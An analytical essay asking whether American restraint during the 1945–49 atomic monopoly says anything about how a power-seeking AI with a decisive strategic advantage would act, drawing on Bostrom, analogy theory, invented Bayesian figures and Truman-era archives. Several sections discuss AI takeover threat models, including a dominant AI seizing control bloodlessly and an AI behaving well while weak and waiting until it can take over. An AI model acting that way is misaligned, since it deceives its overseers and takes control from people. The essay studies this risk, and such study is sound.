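# Whether American restraint during the atomic monopoly is evidence about how a power-seeking AI would act

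## The argument from American restraint after 1945

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own at the end of August 1949. It dropped two on Japan in August 1945. It dropped none on the Soviet Union, its main rival after the war, and it did not use the threat of them to take control of the world.

Those four years interest people who study the risks of artificial intelligence. Some of them fear that an AI system far more capable than people might one day be able to take control of the world, and would do it. Few actors in history have been in a comparable position, and the United States during the atomic monopoly is an obvious candidate. If it could have dominated everyone else and chose not to, perhaps an AI with the same opportunity would choose not to either. The question here is how strongly American restraint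 supports that conclusion about an AI acting on its own goals. A government that uses a powerful AI against its rivals is a separate problem, for which 1945 is a much closer precedent.

### The four years

The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In *Superintelligence*, a book on what machines much more intelligent than people might do, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compares that gap of about 49 months with other races between the two countries. By his rough count, the second country took about 36 months to catch up on the fusion bomb, four on satellites and one on putting a person into space. So the lead in fission bombs was long. The Americans also stayed ahead for a while after 1949, because the Soviet Union still had to build an arsenal after its first test.

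Bostrom sketches two ways, both proposed at the time, that Washington could in theory have turned that lead into lasting control. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and then threatened or carried out strikes on the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme. Or it could have used its bombs to bargain for a strong world authority, a United Nations without vetoes that had its own nuclear monopoly and a mandate to stop anyone else from building the weapon.

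### What Russell and von Neumann proposed

The two famous supporters of force were Bertrand Russell, a British philosopher long active in anti-war movements, and John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped create game theory and later helped shape American nuclear strategy. Their proposals differed, and accounts of Russell's disagree, but writers often group them as advocates of preventive war, meaning a war begun to stop a rival from growing stronger rather than to meet an imminent attack.

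Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, examined Russell's speeches, articles and letters from 1945 to 1948. Perkins distinguishes three positions: calling for war outright, calling for war *unless* Moscow accepts international control of atomic energy or armaments and expecting it to give way, and making the same conditional call but expecting it to refuse. Perkins finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly favoured such an ultimatum and thought it would probably work. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong alliance could invite Russia to join it or face war, and that he was inclined to think Russia would acquiesce. In early 1948 the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet refusals made him less confident. In May he wrote in a private letter to Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", but still recommended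 the ultimatum. Perkins knows of no other place where Russell recommended it while expecting Moscow to refuse.

Newspapers reported Russell's position as more extreme than he had stated it. After he gave a talk at Westminster School in November 1948, the *Daily Worker* ran the headline "Earl Russell Calls for Atom War". Russell denied that he had urged this, and Perkins thinks the denial was accurate, because Russell had spoken of what would follow if Soviet policy did not change. A 1945 letter has also been used to present him as an advocate of war. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a short notice of William Poundstone's book about von Neumann, cites the letter and counts Russell among those who argued for immediate attack. Russell wrote in it that only an American war on Russia within two years and a world empire built on the bomb could save the world, but as Perkins quotes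 the letter, he called this "a thing which I should not dream of advocating".

Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell's policy should not be called preventive war, because Russell meant his threat to prevent a war. In a reply, Perkins said that he essentially agreed and did not much mind what people called the policy so long as they were clear about its content. Russell was not bluffing. He told an interviewer in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

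Von Neumann's reported view did not include an ultimatum. According to Bostrom, he believed war with Russia was inevitable, and he is widely quoted as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quotation's origin is uncertain. *American Heritage* reports that *Life* magazine printed it in 1950, while Bostrom cites a 1957 article. If the remark dates from 1950, von Neumann made it after the Soviet test, so it is poor evidence of what he urged during the monopoly. Bostrom also allows that von Neumann may have said it to impress hawks in the McCarthy years, and thinks it is impossible to know whether he would have launched a strike if the decision had been his.

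Neither man had the power to make that decision, but their views show that people seriously considered the option, and a country gets little credit for forgoing something that never occurred to anyone. They also show that a clever person would not necessarily have chosen restraint. Russell had thought about war and peace for decades, and he supported the threat for about three years. Washington also had two separate options to decline, the strike and the ultimatum. A government unwilling to kill millions might still be willing to threaten to, especially if it shared Russell's early optimism that the other side would back down.

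### The Baruch Plan and the outcome

The United States proposed a version of this bargain in June 1946, when its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international agency would control the mining of uranium and thorium and run the world's nuclear plants. If other countries promised not to build bombs and accepted inspection, the United States would give up its own. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over penalties for violations, so that none of them could block its own punishment.

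Stalin refused the American offer. Bostrom writes that Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order, so that the Americans would destroy their bombs before discussing controls and inspections. Talks went on into 1948 without result. Some historians have questioned whether the American offer was a genuine attempt at cooperation.

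The plan complicates the claim of American restraint, because American leaders did try to turn a temporary monopoly into a permanent worldwide authority on terms that suited them. But they did not impose the plan when it was rejected. Events then came closer to a fallback that Russell had described in an October 1945 article quoted by Perkins, in which the United States would keep its monopoly for the present and protect any country that allied with it and built no bombs. Perkins reads this as anticipating NATO. The monopoly ended with the Soviet test, and a long and dangerous arms race followed.

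### The argument in steps

Bostrom calls the kind of lead at issue a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology or other means large enough to allow complete world domination. An actor that fully used such a lead could create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a single AI, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. A power-seeking AI is one that tries to gain or keep control over resources and people because control serves its goals, whatever they are.

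The most important distinction is between restraint by preference and restraint by lack of opportunity. Restraint by preference is holding back from an action that would succeed because one does not want to do it. Restraint by lack of opportunity is holding back because the action would fail or its drawbacks would be too great. A man who walks past his neighbour's open door because he has no wish to steal shows the first. If he walks past because the neighbour has a dog, he shows the second, and he might steal if the dog were gone.

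With these terms the reassuring argument runs as follows.

1. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It could have used that advantage to dominate the world, and it preferred not to.
3. So an actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without going on to dominate.
4. So an AI with a decisive strategic advantage might also hold back.

Step 3 follows from the first two, since a single exception is enough to refute a rule. But hardly anyone defends the rule that every actor with such a lead will use it, and Bostrom certainly does not. Step 4 is also safe if "might" means only that an AI's restraint is possible. But it is reassuring only if it means that the American case should raise our estimate of how likely an AI is to show restraint.

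The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The observation here is American conduct between 1945 and 1949, and the hypothesis is that a dominant AI would hold back. If the Americans would have been about as likely to act as they did whatever AI systems turn out to be like, the ratio is close to one, and the history should barely change our confidence in the hypothesis.

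The argument also assumes that an AI could get that far ahead. In a guest note in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano pointed out that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. If he is right, lack of opportunity might hold an AI in check, and its preferences would matter much less. The comparison with 1945 concerns the case where an AI does have such a lead and could take control if it chose to.

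### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom brought up the American monopoly himself, but called it only "vaguely analogous". He named five things that might stop a human organisation from using a decisive advantage, and considered whether they would also stop a superintelligent AI, meaning one far beyond human ability.

- **Diminishing returns.** A state will not usually stake all its territory on a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion, because further gains are worth less and less to it, but an AI could have goals for which twice the resources are simply twice as good.
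- **Rules that do not maximise.** People often settle for what is good enough, refuse certain acts whatever the benefit or act out a social role, and an AI need not do any of these.
- **Uncertainty about the result.** Revolutions often disappoint the people who make them, which gives a human planner pause before an irreversible step without precedent, whereas a superintelligence might see more clearly how things would turn out.
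- **Internal coordination.** Members of a group that seizes power have to worry that a smaller faction will push them out next, and an AI that is a single unified agent has no factions.
- **Cost.** World conquest by nuclear war would have carried an almost unthinkable price even during the monopoly, but a large enough technological lead could make a takeover cheap.

Bostrom argues mostly that an AI need not have these restraints, not that it will lack them. Nothing in the list rules out an AI that values additional resources less and less as it gains more, or one that refuses certain acts outright. He concludes only that the considerations point to "an increased likelihood" that a superintelligent power with a large enough lead would use it. This weakens the reassuring argument, which requires the AI to have the American restraints or some good substitute for them, but Bostrom is not predicting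 that the AI will seize power. He also notes a limit to the fourth item: if a group of people controls the AI, the old fear of being pushed out may apply to that group.

Two of his hypothetical cases raise a harder problem for anyone who attributes American restraint to conscience. In the first, a country is so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without killing or hurting anyone. In the second, a country could persuade the world's populations to lay down their arms. If the purpose were to benefit everybody, say through a fair and representative world government, he is not sure there would even be a cogent moral objection. The restraint of 1945 to 1949 was restraint from mass killing, or from threatening it. An AI could share that scruple completely and still take control if it had a way to do so without bloodshed.

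### Where the argument can fail

The argument can fail, first, by misreading the history. Perhaps the American advantage was never decisive. A commenter in Grace's reading group doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from the German invasion. Or perhaps the advantage was decisive, but something other than preference held American leaders back. Bostrom's five factors include both preferences and limits on opportunity. Cost and uncertainty look like lack of opportunity. A flat refusal to do certain things is purely a preference, and a distaste for large gambles is at least close to one.

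Coordination is hard to classify because a state is made up of many people. It has internal checks, meaning people or bodies that can refuse, delay or reverse its decisions. Its leaders also face accountability, meaning that others can punish them or withdraw support for what they do. A president who wanted to strike but could not persuade his cabinet, or who feared the voters, would have left much the same outward record as one who found the idea abhorrent.

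The other weak point is the inference from what one kind of actor did to what another kind would do. This problem remains whatever the history shows. Even if a historian proved that Truman refused to attack on moral grounds, an AI might have no moral objection to attacking. An AI might also have its own reasons to hold back, even if the Americans of 1945 did so only because they were too weak to do anything else.

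It makes sense to start by assuming, for argument's sake, that American leaders could have subdued the Soviet Union with bearable losses, knew they could, and did not want to. Any remaining doubt about the AI is then about whether the American case applies to it. The archives still matter because they may show where the leaders' preference came from. A preference that came from a religious upbringing or from life in a democracy gives us less reason to expect the same of a machine than one that almost any powerful agent would have in that position.

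## When one actor's conduct is evidence about another's

The inference from American leaders to a powerful AI is an argument by analogy. Two things are alike in some ways and one of them has a further feature, so perhaps the other has it too. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives an example from pharmacology. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was looking for compounds to relieve spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. Meperidine also resembled morphine chemically, so he guessed that it would dull pain as morphine does. Later tests on animals and people confirmed his guess.

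### What makes an analogy carry weight

Bad arguments can also have that form. Bartha takes an absurd example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent lines do. We therefore cannot judge the strength of an analogy by counting resemblances. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal rule can determine it either.

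In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a causal test for arguments by analogy. In the case we know, the features that both cases share must be causally connected to the feature we want to infer in the other case, and we must have no compelling reason to deny the same kind of connection there. The cases must also not differ in anything essential, roughly meaning anything closely tied to those causes. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable once they learned that the total amount of heat can change, because a constant total was central to the theory of fluids.

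Bartha thinks Hesse's conditions are too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, only a strong correlation. Bartha requires only that the known case show a clear connection between the shared features and the feature being inferred, and that there be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

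One case cannot establish a correlation between dominance and restraint, so the argument needs a cause of restraint that the United States and a dominant AI share. By assumption, both have an enormous lead over everyone else, but that lead did not cause American restraint. If anything, it tempted the United States to act with less restraint.

A similarity can even make the conclusion less likely. Bartha gives the example of an argument that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, yet ancient Mars is the better candidate for life because cold makes life less likely. Similarly, the size of the American lead makes 1945 a memorable comparison but gives no reason to expect restraint from an AI. The comparison gives such a reason only if an AI would share whatever made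 American leaders hold back.

### An invented example in numbers

Let G be the hypothesis that some cause of restraint is present in any capable agent, including people, governments and machines. For example, anyone who plans well enough might see that conquest destroys things they could have used. Suppose our confidence in G is 0.3 before we take American conduct into account, and that if G is true, the United States had a 0.9 probability of holding back. All the numbers here are invented. The second is below 1 because something stronger can override a cause of restraint.

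The result depends on how likely American restraint was if G is false. If that probability is 0.7, Bayes' theorem gives

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 0.36.

If it is 0.3, the second term in the denominator shrinks to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and G rises to about 0.56.

| Probability of restraint if G is true | Probability of restraint if G is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in G afterwards |
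|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | about 1.3 | about 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | about 0.56 |

The 0.7 makes sense if American leaders had many reasons to hold back that were particular to their situation, such as a public tired of war, a tradition that condemned surprise attack, or colleagues who would have refused to go along. Any of these could have led them to hold back, whether or not machines have anything similar.

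The 0.3 fits a history in which those reasons were absent or weak. The leaders would have been secure in office, with an easy and reliable way to win, no particular moral objection to killing foreigners, and advisers pressing them to act, yet they would still have held back. There is some evidence for this history, since the same government had just destroyed two Japanese cities and so did not object to atomic bombing as such, although it did this during a war already under way.

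The lower figure is harder to defend than it looks, because even if G is false, some cause of restraint might be present in every human government and in no machine. Call this hypothesis N, and suppose we give probability 0.3 to G, 0.4 to N and 0.3 to there being no general cause. Truman's government was human, so under N, as under G, its restraint had probability 0.9. If restraint has probability 0.3 when there is no general cause, then the American case raises the probability of G to 0.375 and of N to 0.5, and lowers the probability of no general cause to 0.125.

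G has become a little more probable, and N's probability has risen slightly more. The odds between them are still three to four, and no amount of good behaviour by human governments would change them, because both hypotheses make that behaviour equally likely. The result therefore matters only if G covers AI. If "any capable agent" comes to mean "any capable government", the arithmetic still works but the answer is about governments.

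Even if G covers machines, it does not determine what a particular AI would do. Suppose a dominant AI would hold back with probability 0.8 if G is true and 0.4 if it is false. Before we count the American case, the chance of restraint is 0.52. Counting it raises that chance to about 0.54 with the 0.7 figure from the table, and to about 0.63 with the 0.3 figure.

We also risk counting the case twice. Most people who ask this question already know that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, and their starting confidence in G may reflect that. Bartha describes this as a general problem with treating analogies as evidence, since the information in an analogy is usually part of what we already believe. The 0.3 has to be the confidence we would have had without knowing how 1945 to 1949 turned out, which is hard to estimate.

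### One case, chosen for its ending

Bartha cites the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, who argues that one careful experiment can be enough to support a general claim when the experimenter controls the materials and has secure background knowledge. For example, a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample learns something about other samples of the same substance. Governments vary far more than pure samples do, and nobody can rerun the late 1940s with a different president to see whether the outcome changes.

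Selection bias further weakens the analogy. Some philosophers have tried to treat the known similarities between two things as a random sample of all their properties. Bartha objects that "the presentation of an analogical argument is always partisan", since an advocate picks out similarities and a critic picks out differences. The choice of precedent is partisan too. Someone who wants to reassure people about powerful AI will cite the atomic monopoly because it ended without an American attack, while someone who wants to alarm them can cite many conquerors.

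Choosing a case because the actor held back can make it much weaker evidence. Suppose there have been ten dominant powers, each of which holds back with probability 0.9 if G is true and 0.3 if G is false, independently of the others. An advocate looks through all ten and reports one that held back. The advocate is practically certain to find one if G is true, and has about a 97 percent chance of finding one if G is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.03, compared with 3 for a power chosen at random, and the report raises the probability of G only from 0.3 to about 0.31.

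The American case deserves only a partial discount for having been chosen with its outcome known. It was the only atomic monopoly there has ever been, so people looking for a state with something like a decisive strategic advantage would probably have chosen it whatever Truman had done. A fairer procedure would be to list dominant powers by the size of their advantage, before looking at how they used it, and then count how many showed restraint.

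### How policymakers have used analogies

Governments have made large decisions by this kind of reasoning. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argued that leaders use historical analogies to help make decisions, not only to justify them afterward. He studied the American decision to intervene in Vietnam, using interviews with senior officials and declassified documents. According to Khong, three analogies can account for the American choices: the Korean War, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, and the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He drew on cognitive psychology to explain why policymakers so often use such analogies badly.

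The Munich analogy particularly influenced President Lyndon Johnson. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) recounts that while he was deciding on Vietnam, he wrote himself a note that read "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly warned him that it was not. Johnson had a causal explanation, that giving way encourages an aggressor, and applied it to Vietnam, where that cause may not have been present. Hesse's conditions are supposed to identify this kind of mistake.

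Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who wrote about how officials use history, found a similar problem in Truman's decision to send troops to Korea in 1950. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, they thought Truman tended to draw false analogies from the past. They still supported his initial decision, so false analogies don't always lead to bad decisions.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a deliberately simple method in which officials write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming, and then list likenesses and differences whenever someone offers an analogy. We know that the United States had an atomic monopoly and that no attack followed. It is less clear how well an attack would have worked or why American leaders did not order one. In the AI case, nearly everything is presumed, including the lead, the goals and the freedom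 to act on them.

People also disagree about what AI should be compared with. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how people use it or what unintended effects it has. He lists nuclear weapons under use, as a comparison for AI as a critical strategic asset. The comparison draws attention to races between states and to the spread of the technology.

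The argument from American restraint compares AI to the government that had the bomb, whereas comparing AI to nuclear weapons treats it as the bomb itself. The two comparisons are easy to confuse. Someone used to thinking of AI as a weapon may imagine a leader like Truman deciding whether to use it, but in the case considered here no such person controls the AI.

Other comparisons on Maas's list lead to different expectations. Calling AI "our creation", a child of human minds, suggests that it might inherit human scruples. The comparison to an optimisation process does not suggest this, and Maas notes that it serves as a warning against reading human motives into an AI's behaviour.

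He does not oppose analogies, but he warns that several are always available, and that a bad one can miss an important trait of the technology or credit it with one it lacks. He also says that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That may be a sensible rule for policy debates, but it is too loose here, because a prediction that an AI would hold back can be false.

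### The power shift problem

Even if the analogy otherwise holds, restraint at one level of power may not predict restraint at a much higher one. Patell and Guest (2026) address this problem for the United States in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how a country that might gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI could convince its rivals that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival, so that the rivals would not start a preventive war. They are unsure whether such an advantage is technically possible, and they are writing about governments that control AI rather than an AI acting for itself. But a frightened rival has to infer future conduct from past conduct, and so does anyone who hopes that a dominant AI would be as restrained as Truman.

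One obstacle is the power shift problem. Conduct when the possible gains are small may be weak evidence of conduct when they are vast. In one model of the problem, a state is either restrained, and gains nothing from using its advantage against others, or aggressive, and gains an amount V. A public promise helps only if the state would lose at least V by breaking it. If V is control of the world, damage to the state's reputation would be too small a loss to meet that condition.

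The model also shows why good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence. An aggressive state that revealed itself early would bring on the preventive war it wants to avoid, so it copies the restrained state and waits. The restrained state cannot distinguish itself by spending heavily to look peaceful, because the aggressive state gains more from avoiding an early war and will match the expense. In the basic version of the model, there is no equilibrium in which only the restrained state sends the reassuring signal. Both kinds of state behave alike, so the likelihood ratio is one. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive state would rather fight at once than make a binding promise and leave its advantage unused.

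They still give a record of restraint some weight. They say that a reputation for restraint makes promises more believable, and that a rival unsure of American intentions may need only a little reassurance to refrain from war.

If the United States already had its advantage from 1945 to 1949, it was not holding back until it gained one. Its restraint is therefore better evidence than the good conduct of a state or an AI that is still weak and may be waiting. However, an actor that resists a small temptation may not resist a larger one. American leaders turned down a prize that they could have won only with heavy losses, and Bostrom argued that an AI might win it with small ones.

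This problem applies to AI almost unchanged, because it depends on gains and costs, not on what kind of actor weighs them. An AI that wanted control but could not yet take it would have the same reason to behave well as Patell and Guest's aggressive state. The American case avoids the problem only if American leaders' restraint did not depend on how much they stood to gain, and an AI's restraint would not either.

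### The type shift problem

The type shift problem is that an actor's aims can change as its power grows. Patell and Guest expect this of a government because new people take office and those already there come to want different things, perhaps more so as domination comes within reach. They connect this with the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely.

Even a small chance of such a change can make a sincere promise too weak to prevent war. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive by the time it has its advantage. Let *c* be the rival's loss from fighting a preventive war, and *L* its loss if the other state later turns on it. The rival keeps the peace only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*L*. If losing its sovereignty would be twenty times as bad as fighting now, a risk above five percent makes war the better choice.

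The atomic monopoly is mildly encouraging evidence about human leaders, since the United States did not turn to conquest in the four years it lasted. But Truman was president throughout, so the case does not show what would have happened under another president.

Only part of this problem carries over to AI. An AI does not face elections or retire, and the claim that power corrupts is about human psychology, so it might not hold for a machine. If its goals stayed fixed, a restrained AI could be more dependable than any government.

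The AI's conduct could still change if its developers retrained it, or if it helped build a successor with different aims. Patell and Guest raise the second possibility as a problem for American promises, because a guarantee about one system is of little use unless that system passes it on to its successor, and so on. They also point out that officials have never experienced anything close to overwhelming power. The same would be true of an AI that never had the chance to take over during training. It could behave differently when the chance came, even if nothing inside it had changed, and nobody would have seen beforehand what it would do.

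### Weak evidence about something nobody has seen

The best defense of the analogy is that we have nothing much better. Nobody has seen what an AI far more capable than people does with a decisive advantage. We can observe current AI systems directly, but they are not in that position. If we rejected every indirect comparison, we would have to rely on theory alone, which has also led to errors.

Other fields also draw conclusions from indirect comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how archaeologists interpreted marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots from Peru. Potters in Peru today use such marks to identify their own work in a shared kiln, so the archaeologists inferred that the ancient marks probably showed ownership too. Physicists cannot visit a black hole, but they can study laboratory systems whose equations match those in their models of black holes. Some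 philosophers have argued that effects seen in these systems are evidence about real black holes. Even this is disputed, because critics say nobody knows whether the equations describe actual black holes. The comparison between Truman's cabinet and an AI has no such matching equations to support it.

A closer parallel is an argument that the philosopher Thomas Reid made in 1785. The other planets orbit the sun as the earth does, the sun lights them, and some have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they have inhabitants. Reid also had one favourable case and knew very little about the others. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, found his argument suggestive because it claimed so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because so much that might matter was unknown. Their views are compatible, because an analogy can show that an idea deserves investigation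 without making it probable. The American case shows at least that it is worth investigating whether a capable agent might have its own reasons to hold back.

A likelihood ratio of 1.3 is small, but evidence of that strength can add up. Archaeologists build firm conclusions by combining moderate analogies with other kinds of evidence, and three independent observations with a ratio of 1.3 would raise the probability of G from 0.3 to about 0.48. But three human governments that held back might all have done so for the same human reasons. The observations would then not be independent, and the second and third would add much less than the first.

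More cases of that kind would also not change the odds between G and N. To change them, we need evidence that bears on machines, either from the behaviour of AI systems or from an argument that any agent with such an advantage would have reason to hold back. Historians can still help refine the 0.7, which depends on how many of the American leaders' reasons for restraint a machine would not share.

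## What the archives show about why the United States held back

The clearest official statements against preventive war date from 1950, after the Soviet test had ended the atomic monopoly. From the monopoly years we have proposals to attack, a policy paper on what to do if war came, and very little from President Truman himself. The archives show that officials presented him with the option of attacking, but much less clearly why he did not take it.

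### Proposals that reached the president

People inside the government made arguments similar to Russell's. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone 2003) collects several. A few months after Japan surrendered, an intelligence committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended an atomic strike if Soviet science and industry seemed close to being able to attack the United States or fend off an American attack. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, said that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unreliable country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, when Soviet forces blockaded the western part of the city, Defense Secretary James Forrestal and the Air Force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, recommended that Truman consider a war plan that called for about twice as many bombs as the United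 States had.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces how one such proposal reached the White House. A board of scientists and officers spent more than a year evaluating the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. It reported in December 1947 that attacking first would be the only generally effective defence, and that Americans should revise their "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". The Joint Chiefs put brackets around these paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully, and told him that such a large change was a political decision for him to make. Forrestal added a letter explaining that new laws would redefine aggression and require a president, after consulting his cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile thinks the word "retaliation" let Forrestal avoid fully endorsing preventive war.

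Truman did not adopt the idea of preventive war. Silverstone calls his response to its advocates lackadaisical, since Truman never answered them directly before the Soviet test and never commented on it in public. He did put a good deal of effort into international control of atomic energy, and he never ordered a crash programme to build the forces a preventive war would have needed.

Truman's failure to order those forces is better evidence of what he wanted than his failure to attack. A government that badly wanted to be able to win such a war could have started paying for the means in 1946, so its weakness was partly its own choice. But Truman may also have put off the question because he thought he had plenty of time, without ever deciding it on principle. Silverstone quotes McGeorge Bundy, who wrote a history of presidents' decisions about the bomb and judged that Truman firmly believed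 the country "could remain decisively superior for years".

### NSC-30

In September 1948, shortly after the Berlin airlift began, the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president, produced *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, known as NSC-30. *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, from The President and the Bomb, describes the council's paper as one of the first formal attempts, perhaps the first, to make policy on using nuclear weapons.

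Its drafters recommended that the government decide neither for nor against using atomic bombs in a future war. The armed forces should plan to use them, and the president should decide when the time came. The drafters had several reasons for not deciding sooner:

- The military would plan to use every weapon it had anyway, so a decision in favour would add little.
- A public decision, even in favour, might confront Americans with a "moral question" before they could see what it meant for their security.
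- Soviet leaders should never get the slightest reason to think that the United States might hold back.
- Western Europeans relied on the American bomb for what sense of safety they had, so a debate about giving it up on moral grounds would frighten them.

The paper also called it "dangerously delusive" for the United States to limit its own use of the bomb before an agreement on international control.

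NSC-30 concerns a war that has already begun, so it does not show whether its drafters would have supported starting one. But the drafters saw the public's conscience mainly as a source of trouble and gave no moral reason of their own for restraint, which is some evidence against the view that officials found the bomb too horrible to use.

Four days later George Allen, the State Department official responsible for public affairs, endorsed the paper. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, Allen (1948) also warned that public opinion might force a president to use atomic weapons even if he was inclined against it, because Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could have avoided. If he was right, the same public opinion that could restrain a president in peacetime could push him to use the weapons once American soldiers were dying.

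### NSC-68

By early 1950 the Soviet Union had the bomb, and a group of State and Defense Department officials led by Paul Nitze reviewed American strategy for the National Security Council. Their report, *NSC 68*, compared four courses of action: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength. It recommended the build-up.

NSC 68 argued that preventive war, meaning an attack not provoked by an attack on the United States or its allies, was "generally unacceptable to Americans". It also estimated that atomic bombing could deal a powerful blow but would not make the Soviet leadership surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow and wreck the free institutions of Western Europe that the attack was meant to protect.

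NSC 68 separately argued that a surprise attack on the Soviet Union would be "repugnant to many Americans". The public would probably rally behind the war, but the shock of responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially abroad, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable international order after the war. The paper called these considerations "no less weighty because they are imponderable" and said they ruled out an attack unless a Soviet blow was on its way or about to come.

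The exact wording matters because later writers sometimes shorten it. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* joins two sentences from different paragraphs, so that "repugnant" describes the *idea* of preventive war. In the original, the word describes a surprise attack. The shortened quotation also omits the passage on military prospects that comes between the two sentences.

Much of the moral case also rested on how the drafters expected other people to react. They were more concerned with what Americans and Europeans would accept than with whether killing millions of Soviet citizens would be wrong. A government that holds back because its citizens would be horrified has different reasons from one whose officials are horrified themselves. The phrase "morally corrosive" comes closest to a moral judgement of the drafters' own, but even there they meant harm to Americans.

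According to a separate chapter of the National Security Council paper, on atomic weapons, the United States could go to war at all only in response to aggression so clear that an overwhelming majority of the public would accept the use of force. The chapter also rejected a promise never to use atomic weapons first, on the grounds that the Soviet Union would take it as an admission of weakness and allies would think that America was abandoning them.

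The drafters also mentioned Washington's other option, the ultimatum that Russell had favoured. They listed among the "present realities" that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into an agreement. They did not explain why, so it is unclear whether they objected to coercion or thought the threat would fail.

Another passage suggests that the drafters did not expect the public's repugnance to last if people became frightened enough. They thought that if the United States withdrew into isolation while the Soviet Union came to dominate Europe and Asia, many Americans might come to favour a surprise attack in desperation. The drafters objected to an attack in those circumstances on practical grounds, because they thought the Soviet Union would probably strike first and even a successful attack would leave an almost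 impossible job of restoring order.

### The public row of 1950

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, a few officials began to say publicly what others had been saying in private. On 25 August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told an audience at the Boston naval shipyard that Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, even "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". According to *What Are We Waiting For?*, a history of the controversy, he said the American revolutionaries had started a war and become "aggressors for freedom", so their descendants could become "aggressors for peace".

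Many members of the public agreed. A New Yorker named Edwin Hopkins sent Matthews the lyrics of a marching song he had written, called "What Are We Waiting For". According to the history, much of this enthusiasm came from ignorance, since Matthews's supporters often had little idea how many bombs the country had or how hard they would be to deliver. They may have been more willing than officials to attack partly because they did not know the attack might fail.

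A few days later General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, where the Air Force trained senior officers, spoke to a local newspaper. TIME's *The Five Nests* reported that he was already giving three- to four-hour private lectures on the advisability of an atomic attack on Russia. "We're at war, damn it," he told the reporter. He denied that he was advocating preventive war, but said that he could destroy Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to, and could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. He later admitted that he had chosen the number five arbitrarily.

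Vandenberg suspended Anderson and said that the Air Force was primarily an instrument for peace. *TIME* reported that Anderson next ran a wing in Texas that trained aircraft mechanics and other ground crew. His punishment shows that speaking out was unacceptable, but not that the government found the idea of preventive war repellent. Gentile writes that Anderson lost his post for publicly challenging official policy and terrifying Americans, and *TIME* noted that many officers had privately said the same thing as Anderson. Vandenberg himself had asked Truman to consider an atomic war plan two years earlier. *Winged Defiance*, a Duke University thesis, goes further and argues that a circle of Air Force leaders drafted plans for preventive war, pressed them on civilian officials and taught the idea to senior officers, all against stated presidential policy.

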